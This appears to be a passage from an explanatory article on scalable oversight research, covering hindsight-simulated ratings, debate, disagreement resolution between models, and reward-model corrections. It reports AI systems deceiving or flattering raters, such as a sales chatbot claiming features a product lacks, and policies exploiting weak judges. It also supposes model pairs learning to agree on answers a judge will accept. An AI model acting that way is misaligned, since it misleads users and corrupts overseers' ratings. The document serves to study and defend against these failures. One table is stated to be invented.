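Some errors become obvious once a person has acted on the advice, so *RLHS* (2025), by Liang, Hu and others from the group behind *Machine Bullshit*, delays the rating until then. In ordinary RLHF, a customer rates a sales chatbot immediately, before finding out whether a vacuum cleaner has the HEPA filter it claimed. In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), the customer first decides what to buy and learns how the purchase turned out, then rates the conversation. During training, language models play the customers and the outcomes are simulated, so nobody has to wait for real purchases.

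Seeing the outcome reduces the average overestimate, which Lang and colleagues call E⁺, because the customer has seen part of what was hidden. With immediate ratings, the models' satisfaction scores rose while customers' real benefit fell. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and real benefit moved much closer together, whether training used PPO or direct preference optimisation. Human participants also reached their goals more often with the hindsight-trained model and were more satisfied with it.

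This comparison partly supplies the control that *Machine Bullshit* lacked, because the two models were trained in the same kind of shop but differed in when the customer gave the rating. Caution alone is also unlikely to explain the gain, because a chatbot that denied every feature would turn customers away from products that suited them, which would also lower their benefit.

The method depends on outcomes that reveal the error. A user who asks about history may never act on the answer. A patient who is correctly told that their chance of disease is 9 percent may turn out to be ill and blame the chatbot, though such bad luck should average out over many ratings. The researchers' theoretical analysis suggests that hindsight can help even when the AI system simulates the outcomes itself, but errors in the simulation won't average out. If the system wrongly puts the chance of disease after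 a positive test at 99 percent, it will presumably simulate 99 ill patients in every 100, and the wrong answer will look accurate.

### One advocate or two

A developer can also change what the judge reads before deciding. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in which two models argue for opposing answers and the judge chooses between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

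Later in 2022, Parrish and colleagues added a round of counterarguments to their reading experiment, but readers did only about as well as those who saw no arguments.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success using language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't, but a tool marked genuine quotations for the judges. Human judges were 88 percent accurate with debate and 60 percent accurate without help, while model judges were 76 and 48 percent accurate. When the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness, regardless of truth, the judges became more accurate.

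The last result does not necessarily contradict the concern that persuasion misleads raters, because both sides of the debate had become more persuasive. The side with the right answer probably benefited more because it had better quotations to choose from. Ordinary preference training differs because nobody is assigned to refute a persuasively framed answer.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested more kinds of task in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all of them when the single advocate in consultancy was randomly assigned a side. Debate also improved on the judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though the gain was smaller than in earlier studies. Kenton later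 worked on the 2026 training experiment in which an unassisted judge rewarded a policy as its accuracy fell. That paper reports that debate reduced such exploitation of the judge.

### Advocates who may change their minds

Debaters have to keep defending an answer even if their opponent has shown that it is wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Two models, called consultants, first answer a question separately. Each then reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict and says which of them has the stronger argument. It can keep its own answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker model then gives the final verdict.

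The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one consultant was initially right. The table gives average accuracy with two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The last row is the accuracy of the better consultant in each pair before any discussion.

| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
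| Two separate explanations | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did about as well as choosing at random between the two proposed answers. It did worse than two separate explanations in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge, question set and consultant pair. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12, but it was slightly less accurate than always following the better consultant would have been. However, a judge might not know which consultant was better. When the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each consultant was right about half the time, disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations.

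Debate can still expose a misleading argument. In one puzzle, the task was to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and to say which intermediate result was correct. GPT-4o defended 6, partly by reframing the question as one about simplicity and saying that its approach avoided fractions. Claude returned to the rules and pointed out that GPT-4o's calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, used only three of the numbers. It then gave a solution that used all four, (3 + 3/7) × 7, and the judge correctly chose 3/7.

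Jiang and colleagues explain the advantage of disagreement resolution with a formula:

accuracy ≈ P(both end up right) × P(judge accepts an agreed answer) + P(they still disagree) × q.

q is the judge's chance of choosing the right side of an unresolved dispute. Debaters never agree, so accuracy is q, which is close to one half for a weak judge. With disagreement resolution, accuracy depends mostly on whether the consultants agree on the right answer.

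Disagreement resolution depends very little on the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the procedure ran successfully on 619 questions. The consultants agreed on 607 of them, and the judge accepted 605 of the agreed answers. The published accuracies imply that at least 215 of the accepted answers were wrong, while the judge rejected at most two wrong ones. Its false positive rate for agreed answers was therefore about 99 percent or higher. The procedure improved the answers the judge received but not its ability to detect errors.

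Agreement between two experts is itself persuasive. The consultants mostly reported high confidence whether they had settled on the right answer or the wrong one, so their stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. Jiang and colleagues did not test the procedure in training, where a pair of models might learn to agree on whatever the judge would accept. They also assume that the consultants generally reason honestly. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate, so the procedure's advantage seems limited to judges who can't follow the arguments.

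### Messages chosen to persuade

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether persuasive messages would disrupt the discussion. On 126 graduate-level science questions, one consultant wrote one, two or four candidate messages per turn. The other model, instructed to ignore whether the messages were true, chose the one that pushed it most strongly toward switching.

| Candidate messages | Correct verdicts when GPT-4o's messages were selected | Correct verdicts when Claude's were selected |
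|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 85 of 126 | 85 of 126 |
| 2 | 90 of 126 | 87 of 126 |
| 4 | 89 of 126 | 84 of 126 |

Differences of one to five questions are too small to distinguish from chance, so persuasiveness had no clear effect. Instructions that made a consultant more or less sycophantic had equally little effect.

The totals may hide opposite effects, because they combine cases in which the more persuasive consultant was right with cases in which it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues report some sign of this, as confidence sometimes became a better guide when a consultant chose the right answer and a worse one when it chose the wrong answer. Choosing from at most four messages is also weaker optimisation than training. The test did not include debate, so it can't show that disagreement resolution resists persuasion better than debate. None of these discussions had human judges.

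### New training examples for reward models

A developer can also correct a reward model's preference for a particular style. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with counterfactual examples, which are altered versions of existing training pairs. They chose pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model to keep scoring the chosen answer higher. They made 500 to 1,000 of these examples for each feature.

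The table shows the average change in percentage points. The middle column is the change in how often the reward models chose the version with the exaggerated feature, and the last column is the change in how often they disagreed with the majority of three people.

| Feature | Chose the exaggerated version | Disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
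| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance would produce. When the researchers trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, the models chose jargon about 23 percent of the time, down from 47.5 percent. People chose it 20.9 percent of the time. The combined training lowered scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, by about 0.9 percent.

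The increases in the last column may come from how the examples were made. The added feature always appeared in the answer that people had already rejected, so the reward model could learn to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. Adding examples in which the better answer has the feature might prevent this. For list formatting, the reward models had originally matched people's preferences, and training made them favour lists less than people do.

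The reward models already chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and training widened the gap. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a developer who thinks flattery misleads raters may want the models to disagree with them about it. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement with people, not correctness, so their results don't establish whether the repaired models became better at spotting wrong answers.

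### Removing a direction from a reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, or vector, and calculates the score from it. The researchers recorded these vectors for matched answers with and without a hedge, then took the difference between the two averages. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the average vectors for hedged and direct answers, the hedging direction is

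p = (h⁺ − h⁻) / |h⁺ − h⁻|.

For any new answer with vector h, they subtract its component in that direction before calculating the score:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p.

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 1 removes the component completely.

Suppose the vector has only two numbers, the first for directness and the second for everything else, and the score is half the first plus the second. A direct answer with the vector (3, 4) scores 5.5, and a hedged version with (−1, 4) scores 3.5. If the correction sets the first number to zero, both score 4. A difference in correctness still affects the score if the reward model represents it in the second number.

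In all five reward models, the correction reduced the penalty for hedging a correct answer, which had averaged 22.6 points of accuracy. It also improved discrimination, because the models now scored direct answers higher on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they ranked incorrectly.

The right strength varied by model. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers. They measured the correlation between the label each reward model preferred and whether that model could answer the question. The table shows the results for three of the models.

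| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Full correction doubled the correlation for the first model but removed most of the useful information from the other two. A developer would have to tune the strength of the correction for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

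Removing a direction for length had a modest benefit. The researchers used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers to each school mathematics problem. Removing the direction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. On RewardBench2, a broader test, average accuracy fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent with the length correction and stayed at 70.1 with the hedging correction. Fein and colleagues consider losses below five points acceptable, which is generous because only about five points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

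The method failed on sycophancy. Removing a direction for agreement with the user did not make the reward models less likely to favour a user's wrong answer without also weakening their preference for right ones or causing another drawback. This resembles a criterion shift. Fein and colleagues conclude that the internal signal for agreement overlaps with information the reward model needs.

### Instructions to automated judges

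The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the judge's prompt. Cai and colleagues tried five such sentences on ten of JUPE's judges. Two were warnings, one of which was "The explanation may bias you." A third was an instruction to summarise the explanation first. The two that worked best were instructions to be conservative about accepting an answer and to work out an answer independently before checking the proposed one.

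With persuasive explanations, the conservative instruction increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25 percent and solving first increased it by 13 percent. Cai and colleagues measured these increases from the rate with explanations alone. Acceptance of right answers was 11 percent higher with the conservative instruction and 12 percent higher with solving first, but this comparison is with the rate without explanations. Explanations alone had already increased the acceptance of right answers, so the instructions may not account for all of the increase.

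The table puts everything on the same scale. The last two rows treat the increases as relative and apply them to the averages for all 14 judges. These estimates are rough because the results for the ten judges may differ.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Discriminability (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42% | 77% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Persuasive explanation | 30% | 87% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
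| With conservative instruction | about 37% | about 85% | about 0.7 | about −0.7 |
| With instruction to solve first | about 34% | about 86% | about 0.7 | about −0.75 |

On these estimates, both instructions made judges somewhat stricter and perhaps slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but judges still missed more wrong answers than without explanations. The effect also varied between judges. The conservative instruction raised the rate at which Gemma 3-12B rejected wrong answers by 22.7 points, but lowered it by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

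The test of solving first was weak because the same prompt told judges to output only their verdict, which left them little room to solve anything. When six judges answered directly, a plain justification raised the average rating of wrong answers by 14.1 points on a 100-point scale. When they reasoned in writing first, it raised the average by 11.5 points. But written reasoning also raised the ratings of wrong answers that had no justification, from 55.5 to 61.9, so wrong answers with justifications were rated higher than when the judges answered directly.

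Asking judges to consider several criteria did not clearly help either. Cai and colleagues told five judges to assess correctness, the use of the image and the quality of the explanation together. Plain justifications then lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 8.3 percentage points, compared with 12.8 without this instruction. Most of the difference arose because the instructed judges rejected fewer wrong answers when no justification was given. When justifications were given, they rejected 35.3 percent of wrong answers, compared with 33.6 percent without the instruction.

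### How to audit a rating scheme

A developer can test their own raters or judges with a small set of answers whose correctness is known.

1. Choose questions with verified answers, and write a correct answer to half of them and a plausible wrong answer to the rest.
2. Write a plain and a persuasive version of each answer, with the same conclusion, facts and relevant qualifications. If the persuasive medical answer concedes that the disease is rare, the plain one must mention this too.
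3. Ask someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test to list the claims in each version, and rewrite any pair whose lists differ.
4. Assign versions to raters at random, so that no rater sees both versions of an answer, and give them the same time, pay and sources as in real rating work.
5. Report the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted for each version, then repeat the test with the proposed remedy.

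The table gives invented results for 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The developer tries two remedies on the persuasive versions: a warning about persuasive language and a set of relevant source passages.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80 | 40 | 70% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Persuasive | 88 | 54 | 67% | 1.07 | −0.64 |
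| Persuasive, with warning | 78 | 38 | 70% | 1.08 | −0.23 |
| Persuasive, with source passages | 88 | 30 | 79% | 1.70 | −0.33 |

With the warning, raters accept 16 fewer wrong answers but also 10 fewer right ones, and they are no better at telling the two apart. The warning would therefore look successful if the developer reported only wrong answers. With the source passages, raters accept 24 fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones, so they are better at detecting errors.

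Cai and colleagues recommend reporting both rates because summary figures can mislead. For example, some researchers report the share of a judge's correct rejections that become acceptances when an explanation is added. That share is 50 percent for a judge that accepts 40 of the 80 wrong answers it had rejected, and also for one that accepts 2 of 4, although the first judge makes 20 times as many new errors.

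With 100 wrong answers and different raters in each condition, the margin of error for a difference between two acceptance rates is up to about 14 points, so the warning's 16-point effect would be barely distinguishable from chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 800 wrong answers per condition.

If the developer trains on comparisons, the audit should include comparisons too. Raters can compare a plain right answer with a plain wrong one for some questions, and with a persuasive wrong one for others. If they choose the right answer less often in the second group of questions, the difference estimates how many mistakes the wording would add to the reward model's training data when only the wrong answer is persuasive.
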